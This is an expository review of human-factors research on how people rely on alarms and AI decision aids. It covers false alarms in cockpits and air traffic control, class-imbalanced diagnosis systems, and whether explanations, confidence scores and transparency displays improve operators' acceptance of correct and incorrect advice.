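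Each failure lasted 30 seconds. Under high workload, pilots with frequent false alarms detected 42% of failures in time, compared with 58% for those with frequent misses and 92% for those with no alarm at all. When pilots were less busy, every group detected every failure. Each pilot faced only ten failures, so the percentages are imprecise, but the pattern suggests that false alarms do the most harm when pilots must attend to other work before they can check.

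The eye movements also show that pilots relied somewhat less on the alarm's silence when false alarms were frequent. During quiet periods, pilots spent 13% of their time looking at the gauges without an alarm system and 5.7% with a perfect one. Frequent false alarms eliminated most of this reduction, raising the figure to 11.3%. With the miss-prone alarm, it was 18.6%.

Operators may also respond to alarms about as often as the alarms are true, which psychologists call probability matching. When most alarms are true, an operator with no other evidence would be right more often by responding to every one, as in the earlier example of the 70% correct system. Matching does even more harm when missing an event is much worse than responding needlessly.

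A response rate close to the share of true alarms does not prove that operators are matching, because an operator who never made a mistake would have the same rate. In the experiment by Dixon and colleagues, 56% of alarms in the false-alarm group were true, and participants responded to about 67% of alarms. These rates are roughly consistent with matching, but participants accepted 93% of true alarms and 35% of false ones, so they were not choosing at random.

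### The 70% reliability finding

People may be better off without an alarm system if its reliability, the share of all its outputs (alarms and silences together) that are correct, falls below a certain level. Wickens and Dixon put that level at roughly 70% in a 2007 synthesis of earlier experiments. Wickens and Colcombe put it at about 75%, and say that people may continue to depend on an aid below that level even when they would do better to ignore it.

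The results for the two 60% reliable aids in the gauge experiment only partly fit this pattern. Participants whose aid gave false alarms were significantly worse at detecting failures than unaided participants. Those whose aid missed failures also scored lower, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Later studies make it harder to treat 70% as a fixed boundary. According to Diack and colleagues, a 2013 meta-analysis by Rein and colleagues associated improved performance with 67% reliability, slightly below the supposed limit. In the experiment with coloured cues, an aid above that limit gave no clear benefit once participants had some practice. The aid was correct in about 81% of cases overall, with one cue (red or green) correct 75% of the time and the other 90%. In the last two blocks of images, participants' d′ was 1.41 without the cues and 1.46 with them. Following the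 cues every time would have given 1.93.

An aid can be more accurate than its user and still improve the user's decisions very little, because the user gives it too little weight. How much it could help also depends on how well people do alone. An aid that is 75% reliable could help someone who is right 55% of the time more than someone who is right 90%.

The 70% figure is least useful when events are rare. The detector with 5,094 alarms, described earlier, is correct in about 95% of its 100,000 cases, yet 98% of its alarms are false. A system that never sounded would be 99.9% reliable, because only 100 cases are real events. In most of the experiments described here, about half the trials contained an event, so their overall reliability figures cannot be applied to a control room where almost every silence is correct.

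### Conflict alerts in working control rooms

Radar recordings from air traffic control allow a direct test of the cry wolf effect because they show both the alert and what the aircraft did next. In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined 497 conflict alerts from five US facilities. They judged each alert true or false and treated a change in an aircraft's path as a sign that the controller had responded.

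Across the air traffic control facilities, 47% of the alerts were false. Facilities with higher false alert rates did not have more unanswered true alerts, slower responses or more cases in which aircraft came too close. The cry wolf effect, in which frequent false alerts make people slower to respond to true ones or more likely to ignore them, "appeared to be absent". Controllers often acted before the alert sounded.

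An earlier Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) study shows why false alerts might do so little damage in this job. Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai (2007), in *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, compared 607 conflict alerts with voice recordings to see what controllers did and when. Controllers did not respond to 62% of the alerts in en route centres, which handle aircraft between airports, or to 44% of those in terminal facilities, which handle aircraft near them. None of the unanswered alerts led to an operational error. In 67% of the conflicts they did respond to, controllers had acted before the alert.

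Controllers watch traffic continuously and plan ahead, so they often already know about a problem when an alert comes. The drone pilots had to look away from another demanding task to learn whether an alarm was true. A controller can lose confidence in the alert and still separate the aircraft on time, but a busy pilot who puts off checking may not discover the failure until too late. The radar data are therefore good evidence that false alerts had not made these controllers neglect conflicts, but much weaker evidence on whether an alert could still help a controller who had overlooked one.

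Such cases are rare, and a sample of a few hundred alerts can easily contain none. The FAA asked for the study by Allendoerfer and colleagues after several incidents in which controllers seemed not to have responded properly to alerts. They also describe an accident investigation that found someone had muffled the speaker for low-altitude warnings with paper and masking tape. Another weakness is that the study compared five facilities, and those with more false alerts may also have differed in traffic or staffing in ways that hid an effect.

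The West African controllers had a far worse alarm, but they too had no recorded incident from a false or missed alert in the eleven months. Most of those surveyed did not inhibit the alerts, and 73% said they usually analysed an alert before acknowledging it. The same share said false alerts increased their workload, and 38% said false alerts reduced their awareness of the traffic. Diack and colleagues suggest that controllers may have coped by anticipating conflicts and by using other warnings in the system that worked well. But there were only two correct alerts, so the record could hardly have shown a tendency to ignore true ones.

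### False alarms and correct but unneeded alarms

Air traffic specialists use "nuisance alert" for an alert that correctly follows the software's rules but that the controller does not need. They reserve "false alert" for one in which the system reacts to an aircraft that does not exist. In the West African data, 258 of the 315 alerts involved fewer than two real aircraft. In the US recordings, nuisance alerts were the more common problem.

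Allendoerfer and colleagues describe several situations in which an alert requires no new action from the controller who receives it. The aircraft may still be completing a turn that the controller has already ordered. The pilots may be keeping their aircraft apart by sight, which the software does not detect. An alert can also sound at the desk of a controller who is not responsible for either aircraft.

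Some unneeded alerts result from warning early. Suppose two aircraft are flying towards the same point and one will turn away in 12 seconds. Software without data on the planned turn predicts a conflict and sounds an alert, although the turn will remove the danger. Waiting longer would prevent many such alerts, but it would leave less time to act when the turn does not happen. Better sensors would not solve this problem, although they would solve the problem of one aircraft with two labels.

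Estimates of how many alerts are unnecessary therefore depend on the definition. Allendoerfer and colleagues put the share of conflict alerts that were unnecessary or a nuisance at 81–87%, which is roughly the share that either got no response or came after the controller had already acted. A conference paper a year later, *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008), gave 62% for en route centres and 44% for terminal facilities, counting only alerts that got no response. Neither set of figures is comparable with the 47% false alert rate from the radar study.

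The reason an alarm was unnecessary may affect an operator's next decision more than the number of unnecessary alarms. If a controller has just turned an aircraft to avoid a conflict, an alert about that conflict is redundant, but it shows that the software detected the problem and gives no reason to doubt the next alert. An alert about a phantom aircraft suggests that the software is unreliable. Both kinds interrupt the controller, who then needs time to resume the previous task. Research on controllers has not separated the two well enough to show whether they reduce compliance by different amounts.

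The distinction also applies to bedside monitors. A loose electrode can cause a false alarm by making a monitor signal a stopped heart when the heart is beating normally. An alarm can also be correct but require no action, as when a patient's oxygen level falls below the limit for a few seconds and recovers before a nurse arrives. A nurse who is with another patient may not be able to tell either kind of alarm from an emergency without walking to the bed. The nurse's position is therefore closer to that of the busy drone pilots than to that of a controller watching the screen, which makes a delay more dangerous.

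### When an AI system favours one answer

AI systems that choose between several diagnoses can make one kind of error far more often than another, even though they do not simply sound an alarm or stay silent. A common cause is class imbalance, where some diagnoses appear much more often than others in the training data. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) tested how class imbalance affects acceptance of the AI's recommendations.

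Forty-six online participants in the UK read lists of symptoms and chose between a cold, influenza and dengue fever. They then saw an AI system's diagnosis and could change their answer. Each person worked with two systems. The balanced one was trained on equal numbers of cases of each disease, while the unbalanced one was trained mostly on dengue cases and tended to diagnose dengue too often. The researchers selected the cases so that each system was right in 30 of 60, which kept the number of errors equal while the pattern differed.

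After an initial mistake, participants switched to correct advice 55% of the time with the balanced system and 12% with the unbalanced one. When they were right and the advice was wrong, they kept their judgment 58% of the time with the balanced system and 75% with the unbalanced one. The unbalanced system thus reduced over-reliance somewhat but increased under-reliance much more. Its users were more sceptical of it but no better at spotting its errors, and they gave up correct judgments about twice as often as they accepted needed corrections.

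von Felten and colleagues interpret this as a reaction to an obvious bias: once people notice that a system keeps giving the same wrong answer, some stop using it even when it is right. There is another explanation. The instructions described dengue as very rare, with only six locally acquired cases reported in Europe. But the cases for the unbalanced system contained many true cases of dengue, because those were the ones it tended to get right. A participant who took the stated base rate seriously had good reason to reject a diagnosis of dengue, and the experiment counted that as under-reliance whenever the diagnosis was correct.

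Base rates did not fully protect participants from the unbalanced system's influence. People often give too little weight to how common a condition is, a mistake known as base-rate neglect. Over the trials with the unbalanced system, participants chose dengue more and more often, even in the answers they gave before seeing the advice, whereas with the balanced system they chose it less often over time. Although they rejected most of the unbalanced system's useful corrections, they gradually adopted the diagnosis it gave most often, so a low acceptance rate did not mean that the system had little influence on them.

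## How an explanation changes acceptance

A system's past errors give operators a rough idea of how often it is wrong, but they seldom reveal whether the current output is one of the wrong ones. Designers often try to help by adding an explanation display, which is anything that appears with an output to say how or why the system reached it. Experiments have tested several kinds:

- The inputs that counted: software highlights the words in a review, or the facts about a loan applicant, that most influenced the output.
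- A written rationale: a few sentences argue for the output.
- Intermediate judgments: a system that combines several sources also shows what it concluded from each one.
- Reasons for error: the operator learns, in general terms, why the system sometimes goes wrong.

Many systems also show a confidence score, an estimate of how likely the output is to be correct. The score doesn't include reasons, so comparing it with an explanation is a useful way to test whether reasons have any additional effect.

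### Persuasion and checking

An explanation can change people's bias towards acceptance (c) by persuading them to accept more outputs, whether or not the outputs are correct. It can also improve discrimination (d′) by making outputs easier to check, which helps people accept the correct ones and reject the others.

Suppose a system is correct 75% of the time, and an operator accepts 70% of its correct outputs and 50% of its incorrect ones. The operator then makes the right decision 65% of the time. A persuasive display might raise the two acceptance rates to 80% and 62%, which leaves d′ at about 0.5. A display that exposes errors might change the rates to 80% and 30%. The operator's accuracy rises to about 70% with the first display and 78% with the second, so an experiment that reports only accuracy can't show which effect an explanation had.

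Learning why a system makes mistakes can make people more willing to rely on it. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet et al., 2003) reports three studies in which students looked at slides of terrain and said whether a camouflaged soldier was present. An automated aid also gave its answer. The students trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make errors they distrusted even reliable aids, unless they had learned why the aid might err. Knowing the reason increased their trust in the aid and their reliance on it, even when the trust was unwarranted.

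Knowing why a system errs could also help people check it, if they can recognise the situations in which it goes wrong. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives the example of a camera's automatic exposure, which is usually accurate but can fail in snow. Experienced photographers know this and override it in snowy scenes. Knowing the reason for errors doesn't help an operator decide which outputs to check if that reason applies equally to all of them.

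### Explanations compared with confidence scores

By 2020 many studies had reported that people made better decisions when an AI system explained its advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that in these studies the system was more accurate than the people. In one of them, people judging whether reviews were deceptive were right 51% of the time alone and 75% of the time with the system's help, but the system alone was right 87% of the time. The whole improvement could have come from persuading people to accept the system's advice more often, and they would have done even better by always accepting it.

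Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the system were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 online workers to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from the US law school admission test. The system was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. Participants with AI help saw the system's answer and confidence score, and some also saw an explanation, which was highlighted words or phrases for reviews and a short written argument for logic questions.

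On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time when working alone, 89% when they saw the system's answer and confidence score, and 88% when the system also highlighted the words behind its answer. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over confidence scores on any of the three tasks. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explanations made people more accurate when the system was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out.

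Participants did not do significantly better when one of the researchers chose the highlighted phrases by hand, which might have made the explanations better, than when the software chose them. Also highlighting evidence for the second most likely answer seemed to make the explanations less persuasive in a pilot study, but it did not significantly improve overall accuracy in the main study.

Book reviews were a partial exception. When the system was wrong, participants who saw an explanation were 5% more accurate than those who saw only the confidence score. People could easily spot most of the system's errors on this task by themselves. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants noticed these errors and learned to rely on the system less, even though its explanations were persuasive.

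*Engaging with AI* (2025) also found that written explanations did not significantly affect how well people matched their reliance to the system's correctness, while showing the system's confidence improved it. An argument for the system's answer can sound equally good whether the answer is right or wrong, but a well-calibrated confidence score varies with the chance of error.

### What the meta-analyses add

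*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Explanations from the AI made no significant difference to either comparison.

Explanations may still have changed behaviour. The analysis pooled measures of overall performance, such as accuracy, so it would show no effect if an explanation reduced under-reliance and increased over-reliance by similar amounts. Bansal and colleagues found roughly that pattern on two of their tasks.

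Another possibility is that explanations help only when people find out whether their decisions were right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the same body of research and found that only 10 of its 74 studies included such feedback. With explanations but no feedback, people and AI together did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. With both, they did better by 0.30, but this estimate comes from only 24 results, and its 95% credible interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48.

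None of those studies varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between them may explain the gap. The comparison also doesn't show that the explanations caused the good results. Bansal and colleagues gave participants feedback after every answer. Those who saw explanations beat both the system and unaided people, but so did those who saw only confidence scores.

A newer meta-analysis seems more favourable to explanations. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. Working with AI improved people's performance more in experiments where the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002). However, the improvement is measured against people working without AI, so if the AI is better at the task than they are, an explanation that merely persuades them to follow its advice will increase the gain. The researchers tested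 many features of the experiments separately without correcting for the number of tests, and describe these analyses as exploratory.

### When checking is worth the effort

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people skip checking when it takes more effort than it is worth. In many earlier experiments, checking the explanation was about as hard as doing the task. For example, someone answering a question about a passage could read either the passage or the system's argument about it, and the two took about the same time.

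If a system is correct with probability *p* and an error costs *A*, an operator who accepts its output without checking loses (1 − *p*)*A* on average. Even a check that exposes every error is worth no more than that. If an error costs 50 cents, a check is worth at most 10 cents when the system is 80% correct and half a cent when it is 99% correct. People therefore have less reason to check a better system, unless checking also becomes easier.

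Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their argument in five studies with 731 online participants. Participants had to find which of four exits a maze led to, with advice from a simulated AI system that was right 80% of the time. Some saw only the system's answer, while others also saw its route highlighted on the maze. Whenever the answer was wrong, the route passed through a wall, so participants could find the mistake by tracing the route.

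The highlighted route made no detectable difference to over-reliance in small and medium-sized mazes, but reduced it in the largest ones, which were 50 squares by 50. In an exploratory analysis, participants also gave more correct answers in the largest mazes. They had not simply become more sceptical, since that would also have made them reject many correct recommendations.

In another study, the system described its route in words ("left, up, right") instead of drawing it. Participants over-relied more with these directions than with the drawn route, and about as much as with no explanation. The directions gave the same route but were much more work to follow. When the drawn route changed colour after crossing a wall, over-reliance fell to zero, although only 15 people saw this version. Over-reliance also fell when a correct answer earned 50 cents instead of one cent.

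These results show that over-reliance is partly a choice about effort and that an explanation can change it. But the mazes were unusually favourable to explanations, because the experimenters made sure every wrong answer came with a visible flaw. When a system wrongly reports a tumour, there may be no visible flaw.

### Which outputs people can check

Fok and Weld argue that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. Their review of published experiments covered 29 tasks. The explanations allowed verification in five, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. In 21 of the other 24 tasks, they did not. In the remaining three they did, but they also did better together when people saw only the system's answer and confidence score.

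Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results had come out, and knowing whether an explanation had helped people could easily have influenced their judgment of whether it allowed verification. The maze studies are stronger evidence because the researchers varied how easy the explanations were to check.

Highlighting text as an explanation makes some answers easy to check but not others. A highlighted sentence from a trusted source is enough to confirm where Albert Einstein was born. But highlighted praise can't confirm that a film review is positive, because the reviewer may go on to say that the film was terrible. Some answers can't be verified at the time, however good the explanation, such as a prediction from a defendant's file about whether that person will commit another crime.

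Fok and Weld describe two ways people can go wrong even if they read an explanation carefully. The system may give a believable reason for a wrong answer, which leads to over-reliance. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) summarises earlier findings that people tend to believe long written explanations that seem plausible without closely checking their accuracy or logic. The system may also give a bad reason for a correct answer, which can lead to under-reliance. If software diagnoses lung cancer but highlights a mark outside the lung, a doctor has good grounds for suspicion and may reject the diagnosis even though the patient has cancer.

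Many researchers want explanations to be faithful, meaning that they accurately describe how the system reached its answer. Fok and Weld think that, for a single decision, faithfulness matters less than whether people can check the answer. A route through a maze is useful however the system found it, because people can check it. A complete list of the numbers inside a model could be faithful but useless to an operator. Faithfulness matters more to engineers who want to find out why a system fails.

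People also need enough knowledge to check a recommendation. In an experiment reported in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, 2024), 200 online participants read short biographies and chose each person's profession from a list of five. About half saw highlights on the words that had most influenced the AI's answer. The highlights reduced over-reliance on the AI for easy decisions, but the benefit disappeared as decisions became harder. For the hardest decisions, the highlights may have increased over-reliance.

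The two experiments used different kinds of difficulty, so this result does not necessarily contradict the maze result, where explanations helped only with the hardest task. A large maze takes a long time to solve, but it has one clear answer, and anyone can see whether a line crosses a wall. Zhang and colleagues counted a biography as difficult if people who had no AI help disagreed about the profession. If a biography fits both a physician and a surgeon, seeing which words the system used does not settle which one the person is. Zhang and colleagues compare this to medical images, where some diagnoses are less clear than others even though the images are equally complex. Explanations should therefore be most useful when an answer takes effort to find but is easy to recognise as right or wrong.

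### Workload and the taste for effortful thinking

An explanation can't help people catch an error if they don't read it. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked online participants to predict which university students would drop out, both before and after seeing an AI's suggestion. Most participants also saw an explanation, and the researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong option in some of the explanations. Of the participants shown this instruction, 87% missed it.

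The researchers later decided that they had hidden the instruction too well. Everyone who found or missed it had already chosen the same answer as the AI, so they had little reason to read on. But careful reading seems to have been uncommon in general, since participants spent less than five seconds on the AI's explanation in 44.8% of cases.

Compared with no explanation, written explanations roughly quadrupled the time participants took over their final answer, while highlights in the data table less than doubled it. Participants took nearly twice as long when the AI disagreed with their first answer as when it agreed. If this holds in real work, explanations will get the least attention when the operator and the system have made the same mistake, even though the operator then has no other warning.

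Final answers that took under two seconds were right 75% of the time, compared with 67% of those that took over 20 seconds. People probably spend longer on harder cases, so this doesn't show that reading explanations led to worse decisions, but it does show that reading time is a poor measure of whether an explanation has helped. Whether or not it helps, reading an explanation leaves an operator less time for other urgent work.

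Some people may be more willing than others to make the effort. Psychologists call a person's enjoyment of effortful thinking "need for cognition" and measure it with statements such as "I would prefer complex to simple problems." Vasconcelos and colleagues found no sign that the effect of explanations in the hardest mazes depended on these scores. In the medium-sized mazes, an exploratory analysis suggested that explanations made less difference to high scorers.

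Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, combined data from two experiments in which a total of 242 people assessed loan or job applications with advice from an AI system. Some saw which facts about the applicant had influenced the output, and others saw general rules that the system followed. When the system was wrong and had low confidence, low scorers copied its answer about 28% of the time if they saw the general rules and 11% if they saw the facts about the applicant. Among high scorers, seeing the facts increased copying from 17% to 24%.

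People who enjoy analysis may find detailed reasons more convincing, or may use them to build a case for the system's answer. But Cau and Spano's result is based on only 133 decisions and narrowly passed the usual test of significance (p = 0.041). The study also had no group without explanations, so it only compares one display with another. This is too little evidence to justify matching operators' displays to their thinking style.

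### Separate judgments and written reasons in a used-car experiment

An AI system that combines photographs with other data usually gives a single answer, which hides any conflict between its sources. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) tested whether showing the judgment based on each source helps people decide when to accept the answer. They tested written explanations in the same experiment and measured the effects separately for correct and incorrect advice.

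The researchers recruited 240 people in Germany and Austria who had experience buying or assessing used cars, but excluded professional dealers and appraisers. Each participant looked at 16 real listings and decided whether the asking price was reasonable or overpriced. Three car experts had already judged each listing, and their verdict counted as the right answer. The advice came from the language model GPT-5.1, which judged each car once from the photographs, once from the technical details and once from both.

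Everyone saw the combined judgment, which was correct for 75% of the listings. Half of the participants also saw the two separate judgments. Within each half, 60 people received written explanations and 60 did not. Each row below combines two of these four groups.

| Display | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice overridden |
|---|---|---|
| Separate judgments hidden | 69.8% | 41.9% |
| Separate judgments shown | 74.7% | 35.8% |
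| No written explanation | 69.9% | 40.0% |
| Written explanation | 74.6% | 37.7% |

Showing the separate judgments made people more likely to accept advice but no better at telling correct advice from wrong advice. Calculated from the percentages, sensitivity (d′) was about 0.31 without the separate judgments and 0.30 with them, while response bias (c) moved from −0.36 to −0.51, a stronger leaning towards acceptance.

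Written explanations increased acceptance of correct advice by almost as much, and the small fall in overrides of wrong advice was not statistically significant. These results aren't evidence that the explanations helped people check the advice, because Mishra and colleagues found no significant difference between the explanations' effects on acceptance of correct and wrong advice. The experiment may have been too small to detect a difference, since only a quarter of the advice was wrong.

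Participants made the right decision 61.8% of the time when they saw neither written explanations nor separate judgments, and 66.9% of the time when they saw both. All four groups would have done better by accepting all the advice, which would have made them right 75% of the time. When participants overrode the advice, the judgment they rejected was more than twice as likely to be correct as wrong. The overall gain in accuracy from written explanations was significant in the planned one-sided test. The 2.2-percentage-point gain from showing separate judgments was not significant.

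Showing the two separate judgments changed decisions when they agreed, raising acceptance of correct advice from 70.8% to 80.0% and reducing overrides of wrong advice from 37.5% to 25.0%. It had almost no effect when they conflicted. Participants seem to have treated agreement as a sign that the advice was correct, but the researchers had chosen the listings so that the combined advice was correct 75% of the time whether or not the separate judgments agreed.

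Both judgments came from the same model, which could repeat the same mistake with photographs and with technical details. Their agreement meant nothing here, but the participants had no feedback from which to learn that. Their reaction was understandable, because agreement between two sources is often a good sign. A display that presents the judgments as two opinions can make the evidence look stronger than it is.

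Participants also received a fixed payment, so accuracy earned them nothing extra. If Vasconcelos and colleagues are right, this gave participants little incentive to check, and buyers spending their own money might have checked more carefully. Those buyers might still have failed, because the explanations gave the system's reasons for thinking a price was fair, and a buyer who doesn't know what similar cars sell for can't easily verify those reasons.

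### When a persuasive display pays

A display that only persuades can still be useful, because some of the extra outputs that people accept will be correct. The used-car results make it possible to estimate when this outweighs the harm. Of every 100 pieces of advice, 75 were correct, and showing the separate judgments raised acceptance of these by 4.9 percentage points. The other 25 were wrong, and participants overrode them less often by 6.1 points. In every 100 decisions, the display therefore led to

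0.75 × 4.9 ≈ 3.7 more correct outputs accepted, and

0.25 × 6.1 ≈ 1.5 more incorrect outputs accepted.

If *R* is the harm from rejecting a correct output and *A* is the harm from accepting a wrong one, the display prevents 3.7*R* and adds 1.5*A*. It does more harm than good when accepting a wrong output is more than about 2.4 times as harmful as rejecting a correct one. About 71% of the extra outputs that participants accepted were correct, so the display helps only if the acceptance threshold is below 71%.

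Whether the display helps also depends on how often the system is correct. If *S* is the share of outputs that are correct, and accepting a wrong output is as harmful as rejecting a correct one, the display helps when 4.9*S* is greater than 6.1(1 − *S*), that is, when *S* is above about 55%. With a less accurate system, the display would do more harm than good, even if the system was right more than half the time. With a system that is 90% correct, the display would help unless accepting a wrong output was more than about seven times as harmful as rejecting a correct one.

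Whether a display helps can differ between outputs of the same system. In the earlier case, where failing to respond to an event is nine times as bad as responding needlessly, a display that shifted acceptance by the same amounts would help with alerts if more than about 12% of them were correct, but with silence only if the silence was correct more than about 92% of the time. A designer could therefore have good reason to show persuasive evidence with an alarm but not with a message that all is well.

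These break-even points are rough. They assume that a display would shift acceptance by the same amounts with other systems and costs, but people might respond quite differently to a system that is nearly always right. The shifts are also uncertain. If the true fall in overrides was at the large end of the range that Mishra and colleagues consider plausible, the break-even cost ratio would be slightly above 1 instead of 2.4.

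The same calculation for written explanations gives a ratio of about 6, which would make them safer to use than the separate judgments. But their plausible effect on overrides ranges from a large fall to a small rise. With the largest fall, the explanations would do harm once accepting a wrong output was about 1.7 times as bad as rejecting a correct one, while with the largest rise they would reduce both errors.

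## Explanation displays tested on safety-critical tasks

Explanations could be more or less useful to operators in safety-critical work than to participants in the experiments on film reviews and used cars, where a wrong answer could not kill anyone. Operators usually have training and can often see the data that the system used, which should make an explanation easier to check, but they may have only seconds to check it.

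### Three levels of transparency

Human-factors researchers often speak of "transparency" instead of explanation. Many of them use a model that Chen and colleagues published through the US Army Research Laboratory in 2014. It has three levels, and each level includes the ones below it:

- Level 1 shows the system's goal and the action it proposes.
- Level 2 adds the reasoning behind the proposal.
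- Level 3 adds the projected result, meaning what the system expects to happen if the operator accepts, and how uncertain that is.

Suppose a ship's collision-avoidance system recommends a turn to starboard. At level 1, the officer on watch sees the new course and the ferry that the turn should avoid. At level 2, the officer also sees which other vessels the system took into account. At level 3, the screen adds the predicted tracks and how close the ships will pass. An officer who sees a fishing boat through the window but not on the level 2 display has a reason to reject the turn, but couldn't discover the omission from the level 1 display.

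### Advice on drone missions

In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) asked 131 undergraduates to run simulated missions with drones (aircraft, boats or ground vehicles). On each of 200 missions, the students chose between two vehicles by comparing how long each would take, how much fuel it would use and how easily others could detect it. The importance of each criterion varied, and conditions such as rain on a vehicle's route changed its scores. An automated system recommended one vehicle, and the students had 25 seconds to accept the recommendation or choose the other vehicle. The recommendation was correct 75% of the time, and the students learned after each mission whether it had been correct.

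Every student used a basic display for 100 missions and a fuller one for the other 100. The basic display, roughly level 1, showed how much importance the system gave to each criterion. The fuller display, which covered all three levels, showed which vehicle the system rated better on each criterion, how it calculated the scores and which conditions it counted. If the system had overlooked rain, the rain symbol appeared on the map but not on the graph of the calculation, so a student who compared the two could find the error.

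| | Basic display | Fuller display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 86% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 72% | 73% |
| d′ | 1.81 | 2.15 |
| c | −0.25 | −0.39 |
| Seconds per correct decision | 11.7 | 10.7 |

The fuller display reduced under-reliance and the workload that students reported, with no detectable difference in over-reliance. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft warn designers that transparency may lead people to over-rely on wrong advice, because the students' bias towards acceptance increased. But c, the measure of that bias, moves towards acceptance even if people only accept more correct advice, which adds no mistakes. On these figures, the fuller drone display would be worth having however serious each kind of error is, unlike the used-car display, though it would do little for an operator whose main worry is accepting wrong advice.

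The advice improved the students' choices little, if at all. In 20 practice missions without it, they chose the better vehicle about 83% of the time. The acceptance rates imply that they chose correctly on about 82.5% of missions with the advice and the basic display, and on 86.5% with the fuller display. The students had also had more practice by then, which probably makes the advice look more helpful than it was. They may have gained nothing from the advice unless they could see how the system had reached it.

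### Confidence labels on the same advice

About half of the students also saw a label rating the system as "highly" or "somewhat" confident. Highly confident advice was correct 90% of the time and somewhat confident advice 60% of the time, and the students knew these figures. Overall, the labels had no detectable effect on accuracy, speed, workload or trust.

The students didn't ignore the confidence labels, however. When advice was labeled highly confident, they accepted 91% of correct advice and rejected 64% of wrong advice. When it was labeled somewhat confident, those figures were 87% and 74%. The labels changed how readily the students accepted advice but not how well they told correct advice from wrong, since d′ was about the same for both labels.

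Changing one's bias in response to an accurate label is reasonable, and the students arguably didn't change theirs enough. They were right on about 88% of the highly confident missions, slightly less than the 90% they would have got by accepting every recommendation. They should have trusted the label more if the two kinds of error were equally bad, but if accepting a wrong recommendation could be fatal, catching 64% of the wrong ones might easily justify rejecting a few correct ones.

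### More reliable advice and other drone studies

People have less reason to check a system that is seldom wrong. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a more detailed display would offset this. Its 193 participants did a similar drone task with a system that was correct on either 65% or 90% of missions. One display showed the system's final scores for each vehicle, roughly levels 1 and 2. The other also showed which conditions the system had taken into account and how much each had changed the scores.

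Participants using the less detailed display handled correct advice worse when the system was 65% reliable than when it was 90% reliable, but this difference disappeared with the fuller display. Gegoff and colleagues conclude that transparency prevented the disuse that an unreliable system usually causes. However, their measure was unusually strict because participants had to accept the correct plan and also say whether the system's information was accurate. The system sometimes made a small error that didn't affect its recommendation, and someone who accepted the correct plan but missed the error counted as having failed. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from participants understanding the calculation better rather than from rejecting correct advice less often.

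The fuller display did not stop people from accepting wrong recommendations. Among those who used it, participants with the 65% reliable system rejected 76% of wrong recommendations, while those with the 90% reliable system rejected only 65%. Participants who used the 90% reliable system with the less detailed display rejected 67%, so the extra detail made little difference with that system. People probably rejected fewer of the more reliable system's wrong recommendations because they checked it less. The evidence is modest, because each user of that system saw at most 12 wrong recommendations and the test for an interaction between reliability and transparency was not significant.

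Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, found that people managing several vehicles used advice more accurately when the system revealed more information, without taking longer or reporting a higher workload. In a 2021 study by Bhaskara and colleagues, however, greater transparency made participants less likely to reject wrong advice and worse at telling it from correct advice, according to a summary by Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft.

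A later paper, *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025), also found that a fuller display did not make decisions more accurate, though it saved time. Participants who could choose a display for each mission picked the fuller one 41% of the time, and more often when a mission seemed difficult, but this didn't improve their accuracy either. In the first of the two studies, each mission began with six seconds to look over the raw information, so participants may already have worked out much of what the fuller display would have shown them.

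When Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues combined their laboratory's drone studies, higher transparency improved accuracy on average. The gain seems real but small enough that it may not show up in a single experiment. Most of this evidence comes from overlapping teams using versions of one task. Loft, for example, is an author of every drone study described here except the one by Mercado and colleagues.

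### Explanations of security alerts

In *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026) tested explanations that are harder to verify than a drone recommendation, which people can check with little more than arithmetic and a map. Their system combined network traffic with flight data to look for cyberattacks on drones. Fifty-seven participants with some knowledge of AI audited 20 of its verdicts, of which 14 were correct. One group saw only the verdict. A second had a dashboard showing which measurements had influenced the verdict and how different measurements would change it, and a third could ask a chatbot for the same information.

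| | Verdict only | Dashboard | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final decisions agreeing with the system | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Final decisions correct | 62% | 74% | 71% |
| Correct first judgments kept when the system was wrong | 57% | 29% | 11% |

Accepting every verdict would have made participants right 70% of the time, so the explanations brought them to about the level of the system working alone. If only two verdicts were possible in each case, the table implies that both kinds of explanation raised acceptance of correct verdicts from about 76% to 93%. Acceptance of wrong verdicts stayed at about 70% with the dashboard but rose to 80% with the chatbot.

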